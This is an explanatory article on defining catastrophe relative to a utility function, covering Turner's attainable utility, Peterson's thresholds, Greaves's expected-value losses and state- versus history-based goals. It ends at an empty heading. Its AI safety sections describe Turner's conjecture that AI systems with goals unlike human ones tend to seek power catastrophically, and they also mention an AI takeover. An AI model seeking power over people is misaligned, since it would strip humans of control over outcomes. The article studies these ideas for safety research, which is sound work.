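# Catastrophe relative to a utility function: value-specific and objective catastrophes

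## Utility functions, attainable utility and the origin of the question

A catastrophe relative to a utility function is an event that is disastrous by the standard of one particular set of preferences. The notion comes from AI safety research. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, proposed it in a February 2020 online post, *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, in which he tried to explain why powerful AI systems might do people great harm. Turner separated value-specific catastrophes, which ruin one goal or a few and leave most others intact, from objective catastrophes, which ruin a great many goals at once. The distinction matters because preferences can be about anything, so any event, however trivial, seems to be a catastrophe by the standard of some preferences, which makes the term too broad to be much use on its own.

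Stating this difficulty properly requires a few concepts from decision theory (the study of rational choice) and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards).

### Outcomes and utilities

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose Ana has a free afternoon, and her utilities are 10 for swimming in the lake, 4 for reading in the library and 0 for sitting in a traffic jam. If she drives to the lake, she has a 60 per cent chance of getting there and a 40 per cent chance of spending the afternoon in a jam. If she goes to the library, she is certain to get there.

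*Expected Utility Maximization*, an introductory text, describes the standard rule for such choices in three steps: assign probabilities to the possible outcomes of each action, assign utilities to those outcomes, and choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. The drive has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and the library has 4, so Ana should drive.

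Ana's numbers have no meaning beyond the choices they lead to. If she doubles them all and adds 5, the lake has 25, the library 13 and the jam 5, and the drive still beats the library, by 17 to 13. Giving the jam a 0 therefore doesn't make it neutral or terrible, and neither would any other number. Nobody can tell that an outcome is a catastrophe from its utility alone. It has to be compared with something, and people disagree about what that should be.

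The numbers are also specific to Ana. Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, argued that how much an event matters depends on the person judging it. The example was a traffic jam, which matters a lot to commuters who are running late and little to everyone else. If Ana's sister studies congestion for a living, she may well rank the jam first without violating decision theory.

This tolerance has no limit, according to *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An agent may base its utilities on any property of the future, such as how many people there are or how many of them have ice cream cones, and its preferences will still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These axioms are consistency conditions on choices between gambles. One of them, for instance, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern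 proved that anyone who meets the conditions chooses as if to maximise the expectation of some utility function. The post presents this freedom as good news because it means that decision theory doesn't require anyone to be selfish, and people may care about their families, humanity or animals, but the same freedom also allows agents that care only about shoelaces.

### States, histories and the best an agent can do

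Ana made one choice. For an agent that acts again and again, researchers mostly use a Markov decision process (MDP). In the standard version, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, also adopt, an MDP consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. An agent that passes through the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, after its starting state, collects a return of

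r(s₁) + γ·r(s₂) + γ²·r(s₃) + …

where r is the reward for each state. (Some versions attach the reward to the action as well.) A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value in a state is the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the rule. This is expected utility again, with whole courses of events as the outcomes; *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) defines the value of a policy in just this way, as the expected utility of the trajectory that follows. The optimal value of a state is the value that the best policy achieves from there.

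Turner calls this optimal value attainable utility (AU). It is the most utility an agent can expect to achieve for a given goal, starting from a given state.

Suppose Ana's town has three states: the road junction, the lake and the library. Every hour she can stay where she is or move, and the lake and the library are each connected by road only to the junction. There is no traffic or time limit, and γ is 0.9. For the goal of swimming, every hour at the lake brings a reward of 1. From the junction, Ana can go straight to the lake and stay there, so her attainable utility is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. From the library, she must first spend an hour at the junction, which reduces it to 0.9 × 10 = 9. For the goal of reading, with the same reward for each hour at the library, her attainable utility is 10 from the junction and 9 from the lake.

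If a flood washes away the lake road while Ana stands at the junction, her attainable utility falls from 10 to 0 for swimming but stays at 10 for reading. These figures don't depend on what Ana wants, because one can compute attainable utility for goals an agent does not have. Much of what follows relies on doing so.

An event can change an agent's plans without changing its attainable utility. In the comments on Turner's earlier post *Attainable Utility Theory*, a reader gave the example of a taxi driver whose customer names an address. The address determines everything the driver does for the next half hour, but he has no preference among addresses. Turner replied that the driver has learned something but has not been impacted in Turner's sense, because the driver can get what he wants as well as before.

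Another reader considered the opposite case, a planet of aliens whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out by human moral standards and whom no human can ever help or harm. If the planet blows up, nobody's attainable utility changes, yet the reader thought the news would still feel momentous. To Turner it felt like learning a fact. These conflicting intuitions settle little, but the example shows that attainable utility measures what an agent can still bring about, which an event can leave unchanged even when it is dreadful or wonderful to hear of.

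A goal is state-based if it depends only on which states the world reaches, and history-based if it also depends on how the world got there. A history is an outcome that includes everything that happened along the way. Someone who wants a white house has a state-based goal, while someone who wants a house that has never been any colour but white has a history-based goal. A house that was green last year and has since been painted white satisfies only the first person.

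The reward function of an MDP fits the first person better, because it gives the white wall the same reward today whatever colour it was last year. A reward is Markov when it depends only on the present situation. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three sorts of task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, and a ranking of trajectories. They found that Markov rewards can express many tasks of each sort, but proved that each sort also includes tasks that no Markov reward function can capture.

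A modeller can sometimes get round this by including the past in the state. The state "white" is split into "white, never repainted" and "white, repainted", and an ordinary reward can differ between them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), which examines what rewards can represent, reports that a simple construction of new states resolves one of the counterexamples in this literature. The distinction between the two kinds of goal therefore depends on how much a state records. If every state contained a complete record of the past, every goal would be state-based and the distinction would disappear. It is useful as long as a state is something like a snapshot.

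### What impact measures are for

Turner came to catastrophes through an engineering problem. The designer of an AI system has to specify what the system should do, often by writing a reward function, and it is very hard to write one that leaves nothing out. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes that a designer may find it easy to reward an agent for producing widgets, but would have to foresee an enormous number of possible harms to penalise them all. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the example of an AI that crosses a room and kicks a credit card under a fridge because its designers did not think to penalise that. If the reward function has no term for credit cards, the agent will sacrifice any number of them for the slightest gain on its task.

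Because designers can correct a reward function once they see what it leads to, Turner and colleagues treat specification as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers amend it. But some mistakes have effects that remain after the correction. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place wastes some time, but if it breaks an expensive machine on the way, it will also do less well under the amended reward function, however good that function is.

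An impact measure is meant to quantify how much an agent's action changes things, so that designers can use it as a penalty on the agent's reward. They hope the penalty will lead the agent to avoid large harmful effects, even though nobody has managed to write down which effects are harmful.

This should work, according to *Conservative Agency*, because goals have a lot in common. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean factory floor, a broken vase with every goal that involves vases, and a damaged machine with making anything the machine could have made. The goal that the designers should have specified, but didn't, is likely to be among those affected. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, without any information about which one that is. Turner and colleagues call their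 method attainable utility preservation, and researchers still build on it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, uses it as a starting point for making AI agents act conservatively.

The reasoning depends on harms being shared across many goals. An event that ruined the designers' goal and hardly any other would barely register on such a measure. Such an event is, in effect, a value-specific catastrophe, so it matters how common these are.

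### Turner's post and the two questions

The 2020 post belongs to a longer series, *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. The series aims to explain why some things seem like such big deals to people, whether most agents do best by seeking power, and how to avert catastrophic incentives in agents that maximise utility. In the first posts, Turner argues that impact is a change in someone's attainable utility, whereas earlier work had mostly looked for it in changes to the state of the world, such as objects moved or vases broken. The next few posts, including *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, cover how agents affect one another. The conjecture is that when AI systems' goals differ from human goals, those goals tend to make catastrophic behaviour optimal because they give the systems reason to seek power.

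Turner needed to define catastrophe to make that claim. Using terms he already had, he said that something is a catastrophe for you if it destroys your ability to get what you want. By this standard, the flood is a catastrophe for an agent that wants only to swim, while an agent that wants only to read has lost nothing.

Turner himself then asked how useful the definition is for human beings, given that "literally anything could be a catastrophe for some utility function". He offered two examples. In the first, an agent values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe. Once someone ties one, the agent's attainable utility permanently drops to nothing, since untying the shoe does not change the fact that someone tied it. The goal is entirely history-based, so a snapshot of a world full of untied shoes would not show whether it had already failed.

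In the second example, all possible value in the universe is destroyed if humans lose to an AI at the board game Go even once. Turner was describing a strange way for value itself to be, rather than a strange agent, and he briefly left open that this might be the value people care about. If it is, the catastrophe had happened years before he wrote, because Go programs had been beating professional players since 2015. Turner thought the suggestion rather silly, and it is hard to disagree. But people judge silliness by their own values. The shoelace agent could call human grief over an earthquake silly too, and the definition as it stands gives no reason to prefer either judgement.

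If every event is a catastrophe for someone, calling an event a catastrophe without saying for whom conveys nothing. The word regains some content once the speaker names a utility function. Ana ties her shoes every morning without harm, for example, so tying them is not a catastrophe under her utility function. Even then, it is not obvious how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a robot that knocks over a vase. Its designer would have been better off without the robot, so the robot has done harm by the designer's own preferences, yet hardly anyone would call the result catastrophic. They conclude that a definition needs some notion of degree, and they propose one in the paper.

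The other question is whether catastrophes for one goal differ in kind from catastrophes for most goals. The flood on the lake road stopped Ana from swimming but not from reading. A larger flood that cut both roads while she stood at the junction would prevent both, along with every other goal that required her to be elsewhere. Turner would class the shoelace with the first flood and an asteroid strike with the second. The difference looks real, and it is easy to see when there are only two goals. But the set of all possible goals is infinite, and it includes goals for which a person being stranded at a junction is the best possible outcome, so "most goals" has no definite meaning until someone says how to weigh them.

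## Definitions of catastrophe for a single utility function

With a single utility function, there is no need to weigh goals against each other. Ana's utility function assigns 10 to the lake, 4 to the library and 0 to the traffic jam. A definition of catastrophe should determine which of these outcomes, if any, is bad enough to be a catastrophe for her. Philosophers and AI researchers have based definitions on the utility of the outcome itself, the expected value that an event takes away, and what the agent can still achieve afterwards.

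### A threshold on utility

The simplest definition comes from the philosopher Martin Peterson. Peterson (2002), in *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion*, studied rules for managing catastrophic risks and needed a formal definition to do so. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, a survey of the philosophical literature, sets it out. Every utility function uᵢ has some threshold n, and an outcome o is a catastrophe for agent i if and only if

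uᵢ(o) ≤ n.

The agent can be a person or a whole society, as long as a single utility function represents its preferences. If Ana's threshold is 1, the jam is a catastrophe for her and the library isn't. Stefánsson observes that a toddler's death is typically a catastrophe for its parents but not for society. The definition allows this because the parents and the society have different utility functions, each with its own threshold.

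Peterson also considered slightly more complicated versions, which measure how far an outcome falls short of either the highest utility possible in the situation or the highest expected utility of any available option. For Ana these are 10 (the lake) and 6 (the drive, with its risk of a jam). Suppose an outcome is a catastrophe if it falls short by 5 or more. An afternoon in the library is then a catastrophe by the first measure, because it falls 6 short of the lake. It falls only 2 short of the drive's expected utility, so by the second measure only the jam is a catastrophe.

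Under both versions, whether something is a catastrophe depends on what else Ana could have chosen. If a friend offers her a guaranteed day of sailing that she rates at 30, even a swim in the lake falls short by 20 and becomes a catastrophe, although it is as pleasant as before. This is odd if "catastrophe" is supposed to describe how bad things are, but makes more sense if it describes how bad a mistake Ana has made.

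When nobody has a quantitative measure of utility, Stefánsson suggests choosing a threshold outcome, such as an afternoon in a traffic jam, and counting anything no better as a catastrophe. Some economists similarly define catastrophes as events that push consumption below a certain level or reduce it by a certain amount. These definitions have the advantage that consumption is measured in units everyone can check.

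### The problem of scale

Utility has no fixed zero or unit. Doubling Ana's utilities and adding 5 leaves all her choices the same, but it raises the jam's utility from 0 to 5. If the threshold stays at 1, the jam no longer counts as a catastrophe, though nothing about Ana or the traffic has changed. For the jam to still count as one, the threshold must change in the same way, to 2 × 1 + 5 = 7. In general, anyone who replaces u with a·u + b, where a is positive, must also replace the threshold n with a·n + b.

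Peterson's definition permits this, since it requires only that each utility function have some threshold. But the number then has no meaning on its own. It marks a place in Ana's ranking, somewhere between the jam and the library, and the definition provides no way to find that place. A rule that any utility below 1 is a catastrophe for everyone would be meaningless. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, makes the related point in passing that drawing a substantive line between catastrophic outcomes and the rest requires strong assumptions about how far value can be measured.

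A percentage loss of utility can't define a catastrophe by itself, because the percentage depends on where the scale's zero is set. Someone who falls from a utility of 10 to a utility of 1 seems to lose 90 per cent of her utility. If we add 100 to the utility of every outcome, the same event takes her from 110 to 101, a loss of about 8 per cent. Likewise, a day at 1°C is not 90 per cent colder than a day at 10°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention.

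Attainable utility has the same weakness. When the flood cut Ana off from the lake, her attainable utility for swimming fell from 10 to 0, which looked like a total loss. Suppose we add 1 to the reward in every state, so she gets 2 for each hour at the lake and 1 for each hour anywhere else. Her best plan doesn't change, but every attainable utility rises by 10, the discounted sum of the extra rewards. The flood now lowers her attainable utility from 20 to 10, so it seems to destroy only half of her ability to get what she wants.

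Ratios between differences do survive a change of scale. If an event takes the agent from a to b, and r is some third outcome chosen as a reference, the fraction

(u(a) − u(b)) / (u(a) − u(r))

is the same on every scale, because an added constant cancels within each difference and a multiplier cancels in the ratio. In the example above, let r be an outcome with a utility of 0. The loss is (10 − 1)/(10 − 0), or 90 per cent. After the addition of 100, r has a utility of 100 and the loss is (110 − 101)/(110 − 100), which is again 90 per cent. So a percentage makes sense once somebody has chosen r, and a good deal then depends on that choice.

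### Loss of expected value

Researchers have developed such definitions most fully for existential catastrophes, which are roughly the events that would ruin humanity's whole future. Human extinction is the obvious example, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) explain in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* why it can't be the only one. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth, leaves no chance of escape, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. The takeover had already done most of the damage before the eruption caused the extinction.

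The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers both extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. It places the catastrophe at the takeover, which seems right, but it has a problem if there is a slight chance of escape. If the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out exactly the sort of event that people most want to avoid. If it is one and people do escape, the definition has counted a loss that was not permanent.

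Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose that an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. By "value" they mean whatever people care about, which amounts to a utility function, and the definition works for other agents too. Suppose humanity's future has an expected value of 100, with extinction at 0, and the regime reduces it to 10. Later the last hope of escape disappears and it falls to 1. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count two catastrophes, because each event destroys most of the remaining expected value. With a fixed threshold of 20, the second event would not count as a catastrophe, because the expected value was already below 20.

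They don't say what the fraction is a fraction of. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, fills this gap by comparing every loss with what humanity would lose if it went extinct immediately but painlessly. If V is value, E stands for expectation and X is painless extinction, an event C is an existential catastrophe when

E[V] − E[V given C] > α · (E[V] − E[V given X]).

Here α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but would also accept 50. Since both sides are differences, the choice of zero and unit doesn't affect what counts as a catastrophe.

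Greaves acknowledges that the benchmark picks out very bad events only if extinction would be enormously bad. Some people deny that it would be, because of their views on suffering or on the value of creating new people, and others because of what humans do to animals. For anyone who expects humanity's future to be worse than painless extinction, the right-hand side of the inequality is negative, so even an event that changes nothing satisfies it.

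One reason to define catastrophe by the loss of expected value, rather than actual value, is that an event's actual value depends on consequences nobody could foresee. Suppose that someone helps a stranger across the road and, through a long chain of accidents, this leads to a permanent world dictatorship a century later. Measured by actual value, the kindness was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but perhaps correct, since it wouldn't follow that anybody should spend money on preventing such kindnesses. Requiring the harm to be part of the event itself, as the deaths in a tsunami are part of the tsunami, would exclude the kindness. But it would also exclude extinction, which the concept is meant to cover, because most of what is bad about extinction lies in the centuries that follow.

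Defining catastrophe in terms of expected value raises another difficulty, because expected value changes when people learn new information. In one of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has taken over the world and secretly used AI to make itself permanent. The population remains hopeful until it discovers the truth. The expected value of the future then collapses, so the discovery counts as a catastrophe under the formula above. It would be more natural to say that people have learned of a catastrophe that happened earlier.

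Greaves's solution is to replace ordinary conditional probability with counterfactual imaging. This means asking what would happen if people were to discover the lock-in, holding fixed everything the discovery wouldn't cause, instead of what to expect if they turn out to have discovered it. Discovering that a dictatorship is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the probability that it is permanent doesn't change, and the discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe.

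Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. These would also deal with this case, since a secret lock-in lowers the objective chance of recovery whether or not anybody knows about it. Greaves thinks such a definition is workable but complicated. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the physical chance of whatever actually happens is always 1, so the definition would have to specify a higher-level theory, perhaps of politics, and use its chances instead.

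### Loss of ability

In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner defines a catastrophe as a drastic fall in attainable utility, which depends on the best outcome an agent could bring about. That outcome may be much better than what will probably happen. Turner gives no figure for how large the fall has to be.

Greaves considers something very similar when she discusses humanity's "potential". She first tries defining potential as the value of the best future that is still possible. That value almost never falls. A dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow leaves the best possible future open, and even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. Attainable utility avoids this problem because it is an expectation. If the best available plan has a 1 per cent chance of restoring a future worth 100, and otherwise achieves nothing, attainable utility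 is 1.

Greaves then considers defining catastrophe in terms of the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action, which is in effect humanity's attainable utility. She rejects this definition. Many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to act well. Under a world dictatorship, for instance, humanity's best course of action would presumably include the dictators resigning, so the definition would not count the dictatorship as a catastrophe.

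Whether this is a problem for Turner's definition depends on who the agent is. If the agent is humanity as a whole, including the dictators, Greaves is right. If it is the population under the dictators, the dictators' conduct is part of its environment, and the population's attainable utility has collapsed. A group that can't act as one agent has no single ability to attain utility that it could lose, so anyone who applies Turner's definition to a group first has to decide who belongs to it.

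### Cases that divide the definitions

Expected return equals attainable utility for an agent that is certain to act as well as possible. The two differ when the agent is likely to do less well than it could. Suppose that Ana now enjoys both places, with a reward of 10 per hour at the lake, 4 per hour in the library and 0 at the junction. She is in the library and would stay there for good out of habit. A landslide then closes the library road.

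Her expected return is still 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + …, or 40, so nothing bad has happened by the definitions based on a utility threshold or a loss of expected value. But before the landslide she could have gone to the lake for a return of 0.9 × 100 = 90, so her attainable utility has fallen from 90 to 40. Measured from a return of 0, which she would get if she were stuck at the junction forever, she has lost more than half. Only under Turner's definition can this loss count as a catastrophe, and it can do so even though Ana was never going to leave.

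Losing options isn't enough for a catastrophe, though, because with a single utility function only the best option matters. If the landslide had trapped her at the lake instead, she would have had nowhere else to go, but her attainable utility would still have been 100.

The opposite case is a terrible outcome from which full recovery is possible. Greaves imagines a sadist who, in the 21st century, creates a vast number of people and tortures them all their lives. The victims outnumber everyone expected to live from 2200 onwards, but they have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. The loss of expected value can be as great as in human extinction. A threshold applied to whole histories would also count the case as a catastrophe. Greaves admits that the example is unrealistic, and her preferred definition excludes it by requiring that the loss be permanent,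 to keep attention on the dangers people really face.

Under Turner's definition, the answer changes with time. At the start, the torture will happen whatever anyone else does, so attainable utility is low. By 2200 the torture is in the past, and a return that adds up only future rewards has recovered completely. A reader of Turner's post objected to leaving out past suffering and mentioned the Holocaust. The reader thought that many people still count past suffering, and that it may be so great that it is very hard for anything later to outweigh it. A utility function would have to assign utility to histories to accommodate that view.

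Another reader suggested that Turner's definition is about humans losing control, which would happen even if a benevolent AI took over. Turner disagreed, saying that building a powerful agent that helps you get what you want doesn't destroy your ability to get it. This is consistent with the mathematics, since an agent's attainable utility stays high if its environment contains a machine that supplies whatever it wants. The agent's best action may then be to sit still, so "ability" is a slightly misleading word for attainable utility.

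The threshold and expected-value definitions give the same answer as Turner's here, at least if people don't mind who is in charge. If they do mind, their utility function already includes the loss, which could be large. And if the AI might stop helping when nobody can correct it, the expected value has to include that risk too.

Stefánsson's test case is an accident at Kaprun, Austria, in which 155 people died on a single train. The country mourned for two days, and the regional governor called the accident a catastrophe. Stefánsson contrasts it with the 552 people who died on Austrian roads in one year. Few would call those deaths a catastrophe, since the number had been falling steadily and people saw the decline as good news. Peterson's threshold can separate the train accident from any individual road accident, but it is less clear whether it can separate it from 155 deaths in a hundred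 road accidents over four months.

Whether many road deaths amount to a catastrophe depends on whether they form one outcome. If they all result from a decision to raise the speed limit, Stefánsson thinks we might view them together, and then they may well be a catastrophe. If no single policy lies behind the same number of deaths, it is more natural to see many separate outcomes, none of them catastrophic.

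Definitions in terms of fractions have this problem too. If each of a hundred events destroys 2 per cent of the remaining value, none of them is close to a catastrophe, yet together they leave only 13 per cent of the original value. One definition that Greaves discusses compares expected value at two times, regardless of what happened in between. A hundred small losses can then amount to one catastrophe, but whether they do depends on which two times one picks.

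Two other definitions do not use a utility threshold. In 1980, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney compared risks instead of outcomes. If a risk (p, k) is a probability p of k deaths, then (p, k) is more catastrophic than (p′, k′) when both have the same expected number of deaths (pk = p′k′) but k is larger than k′. Suppose that exactly one person died on the roads every day, while the railways had a 1 in 155 chance each day of an accident that killed 155. Both would kill one person a day on average, but the railway risk would be more catastrophic.

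Stefánsson notes that k can stand for the loss of anything, such as insect species or hectares of forest. A more serious limitation is that Keeney's comparison requires precise probabilities, which nobody has for geoengineering or artificial intelligence. It is also unclear how much people care about the difference. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a 2017 review by Rheinberger and Treich, similarly treats catastrophic risk as a spread in the distribution of losses, and finds more evidence against aversion to such spreads than for it.

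Richard Posner, an American judge, proposed in 2004 that a catastrophe is a harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events" before it. The train accident fits this description, unlike the steady toll of road deaths. Peterson's threshold requires no such break, since the slightest improvement may lift an outcome above n. But Posner's requirement of suddenness excludes any decline slow enough for people to get used to it, however badly it ends.

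### What the label adds

For someone who maximises expected utility, calling an outcome a catastrophe doesn't change which option is best. Ana's drive carries a 40 per cent chance of a jam, but its expected utility is 6, compared with 4 for the library, whether or not the jam is called a catastrophe. Her utility for the jam already reflects everything she dislikes about it, so penalising it again would count the same badness twice.

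In Stefánsson's starker example, expected utility theory implies that anyone who prefers a 0.1 per cent increase in world GDP to the status quo must be willing to take some risk of human extinction to get it. Many people find this hard to accept, though people also take a small risk of being run over when they cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

Those who remain unconvinced want a rule that treats catastrophes as a separate category. Peterson listed conditions that such a rule should meet and proved that no rule can meet them all. His doctoral thesis, *Transformative Decision Rules: Foundations and Applications*, contains two impossibility theorems on the subject. According to Stefánsson, the principles that catastrophe aversion violates are strictly weaker than those of expected utility theory, so giving up that theory isn't enough. Peterson concluded that people should abandon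 "rigid" forms of catastrophe aversion, such as the maximin rule (choose the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad), and considered a "non-rigid" form as an alternative.

A related theorem, which Peterson published in 2006 and Stewart has since generalised, shows how easily such conflicts arise. It concerns the precautionary principle, which gives priority to avoiding potential catastrophes. In one version, people must reject whichever of two acts is more likely to end in catastrophe, and if the risk is the same, the acts are equally acceptable. For example, two medicines might each kill 1 per cent of patients. The first cures 60 per cent and leaves 39 per cent as they were, while for the second these figures are reversed. Under this rule the medicines are equally acceptable. But if an act is better when a bad result is less likely, other things being equal, only the first medicine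 is acceptable.

One way out is to apply the rule only when the risks differ and let other considerations decide between equally risky acts. Stewart acknowledges that a defender of precaution might say this, but also generalises a second theorem of Peterson's, about a version of the rule without the clause on equal risks. The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem had objected that Peterson's assumptions were too restrictive for the cases that matter, in which people often can't compare the outcomes. Stewart's versions of the theorems don't assume that they can. Vaguer statements of the principle avoid contradiction but offer little guidance. Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, complains that the statement in the United Nations' Rio Declaration is compatible with every plausible decision rule.

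The results are a serious problem for anyone who wants avoiding catastrophe to override everything else, but they allow more modest uses of the word "catastrophe".

The term "catastrophe" can mark a constraint, for example. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) compared global warming with the risk of an asteroid collision that wipes out humanity, and found that someone maximising expected value would do nothing to avoid extinction. They prefer a criterion that amounts to maximising expected utility with a restriction on the worst outcome in a catastrophe. Under a rule like this, the decision depends on which outcomes count as catastrophic. But strict constraints can rule out good options, or even every option. If Ana may not risk a jam at all, she has to read in the library even when the chance of a jam is one in a million, and if the walk to the library also carries a tiny risk of disaster,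 she has no permissible way to spend the afternoon.

People also use the word "catastrophe" to warn each other. Someone can tell a stranger that a mountain road is deadly without giving a full set of utilities. The warning is useful because it is crude, but that also makes it too crude to settle a choice between two bad outcomes. In the comments on *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, a reader imagined that somebody was about to release an AI designed to harm people, and that the only alternative was to release a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Releasing the paperclip maximiser would be better, even though it would make a catastrophe practically certain. Turner accepted that some catastrophes are worse than others and compared the word to "good", which people apply to many outcomes that could have been better.

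Finally, theorists need the word "catastrophe" to state general claims, such as Turner's conjecture about power-seeking AI systems. To test a claim about what policies tend to do, they have to sort policies into those that lead to catastrophe and those that don't. The dividing line doesn't have to guide anyone's choices, and it may be somewhat arbitrary, as long as it stays the same throughout the argument.

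## Why almost any outcome is catastrophic for some utility function

Peterson, Greaves and Turner all define catastrophe relative to a fixed utility function. If we let the function vary and take a catastrophe to be a bad outcome, we can prove in a few lines Turner's remark that anything could be a catastrophe for some utility function. If a catastrophe is instead a loss of ability, the claim has exceptions, which depend on what kinds of goals we allow.

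### The proof and its mirror image

Take any set of at least two outcomes and pick one of them, o. Define a utility function u by

u(o) = 0, and u(x) = 1 for every other outcome x.

For an agent with these preferences, o is the worst possible outcome, and its utility is below any threshold between 0 and 1. With such a threshold, o is the only catastrophe for this agent under Peterson's definition. The same argument works for any outcome, so every outcome is a catastrophe for some utility function.

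If o is an afternoon in the library, the agent prefers any other outcome to the library, and it rates the lake and the traffic jam equally. This is odd but consistent. The agent chooses the gamble with the lowest chance of ending in the library, and ranking gambles by a single probability in this way satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

If we swap the numbers, so that o has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has 0, then o is the best outcome and all the others are catastrophes. So no outcome is a catastrophe for every utility function. Even human extinction is the best outcome for an agent that assigns it 1 and everything else 0.

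The proof requires at least two outcomes, since a single outcome can't be worse than any other. It also requires a threshold between the worst outcome and the best. If an agent's threshold lies below every possible outcome, no outcome is catastrophic for that agent.

The proof gives no reason to expect that anyone has the preferences it constructs. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an AI agent that maximises the negative of its designers' true reward function. Such an agent would typically do much worse than one that optimises a reward function chosen without any information about the true one. But the paper is about milder catastrophes, which lie between the uninformed agent's typical performance and the value that the designers have now. These don't require anyone to build an agent with reversed goals.

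### Losing the ability to get what one wants

Under Turner's definition, an event that ranks low is catastrophic for an agent only if the agent could get something before the event that it can't get afterwards.

For any event e, it is easy to define a utility function over histories that makes e catastrophic. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which e never happens and 0 to every history in which it does. While the agent can be sure of avoiding e, its attainable utility is 1. Once e has happened, every history that is still possible contains it, so attainable utility is permanently 0.

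If the agent's best plan avoids e only with probability p, its attainable utility falls from p to 0 when e happens. If p is 0.9, this is a drastic loss. If p is 0.01, the agent loses all its attainable utility, but only a hundredth of the difference in utility between the best and worst histories, so whether this is a catastrophe depends on which of the two we measure the loss against. If e is certain to happen whatever anyone does, like tomorrow's sunrise, p is 0 and the agent loses nothing. Such an event can't be a catastrophe in this sense for any goal, because every history the agent could have brought about includes it.

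State-based goals are harder to ruin. Suppose the world is deterministic, the agent can stay in any state for as long as it likes, and its discount factor is so close to 1 that a short delay barely matters to it. Then an event that moves the world from state s to state s′ is catastrophic for some state-based goal exactly when some state that was reachable from s is unreachable from s′.

To see why, suppose first that the agent could reach some state t from s but can't reach it from s′. Consider the goal that gives a reward of 1 in t and 0 everywhere else. Before the event, the agent could go to t and stay there, collecting nearly the largest return possible. After the event, it will never collect any reward.

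Now suppose that every state the agent could reach from s is still reachable from s′. Whatever its reward function, the agent can't average more reward per step than the best reachable state provides. It can still reach that state and stay there, though it may arrive a few steps later. With a delay of d steps, it loses at most a fraction 1 − γᵈ of the difference in value between staying in the best state forever and staying in the worst, so a patient enough agent loses almost nothing, whatever its goal. For a delay of five steps, this fraction is about 5 per cent if γ is 0.99 and 0.05 per cent if γ is 0.9999.

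Equivalently, an event is catastrophic for some state-based goal exactly when the agent cannot return to s afterward. Because the agent could have stayed in s, s was one of the reachable states, and it is lost if there is no way back. If the agent can get back to s, it can still reach everything that was reachable from there.

Conversely, no event can ruin every state-based goal, because an agent that wants to be in s′ loses nothing when the world moves there. For example, an asteroid strike is not catastrophic for an agent that wants a crater.

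### A shoelace, tied and untied

Turner's shoelace example illustrates the difference between the two kinds of goal. Suppose the lace is either tied or untied, and in each step an agent can tie it, untie it or leave it alone. The discount factor is 0.9. An agent that receives 1 for every step in which the lace is untied has an attainable utility of 10 if the lace is untied now. Its attainable utility is also 10 if the lace is tied, because it unties the lace on its first move and collects the same rewards from then on.

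An agent that wants the lace tied is in the same position. More generally, if the reward is *a* for an untied lace and *b* for a tied one, attainable utility is ten times the larger of *a* and *b*, whatever state the lace is in, so tying it is not a catastrophe for any state-based goal in this small world. If the knot took three moves to undo, the first agent's attainable utility would fall from 10 to 8.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would fall only from 100 to about 98, so the knot would be a nuisance.

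For Turner's agent, whose goal is history-based, the first knot permanently reduces attainable utility from 1 to 0. The second knot doesn't reduce it further because it is already 0.

But if someone cuts the lace and nobody can mend it, the state-based goal of having a tied lace can no longer be achieved. So a restriction to state-based goals rules out only those trivial catastrophes that somebody can undo.

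This is why only "almost" any event is a catastrophe for some goal. An event that was certain to happen is not a catastrophe for any goal. An event that somebody can fully undo is not a catastrophe for any state-based goal, though it can be for other goals.

### How much a state records

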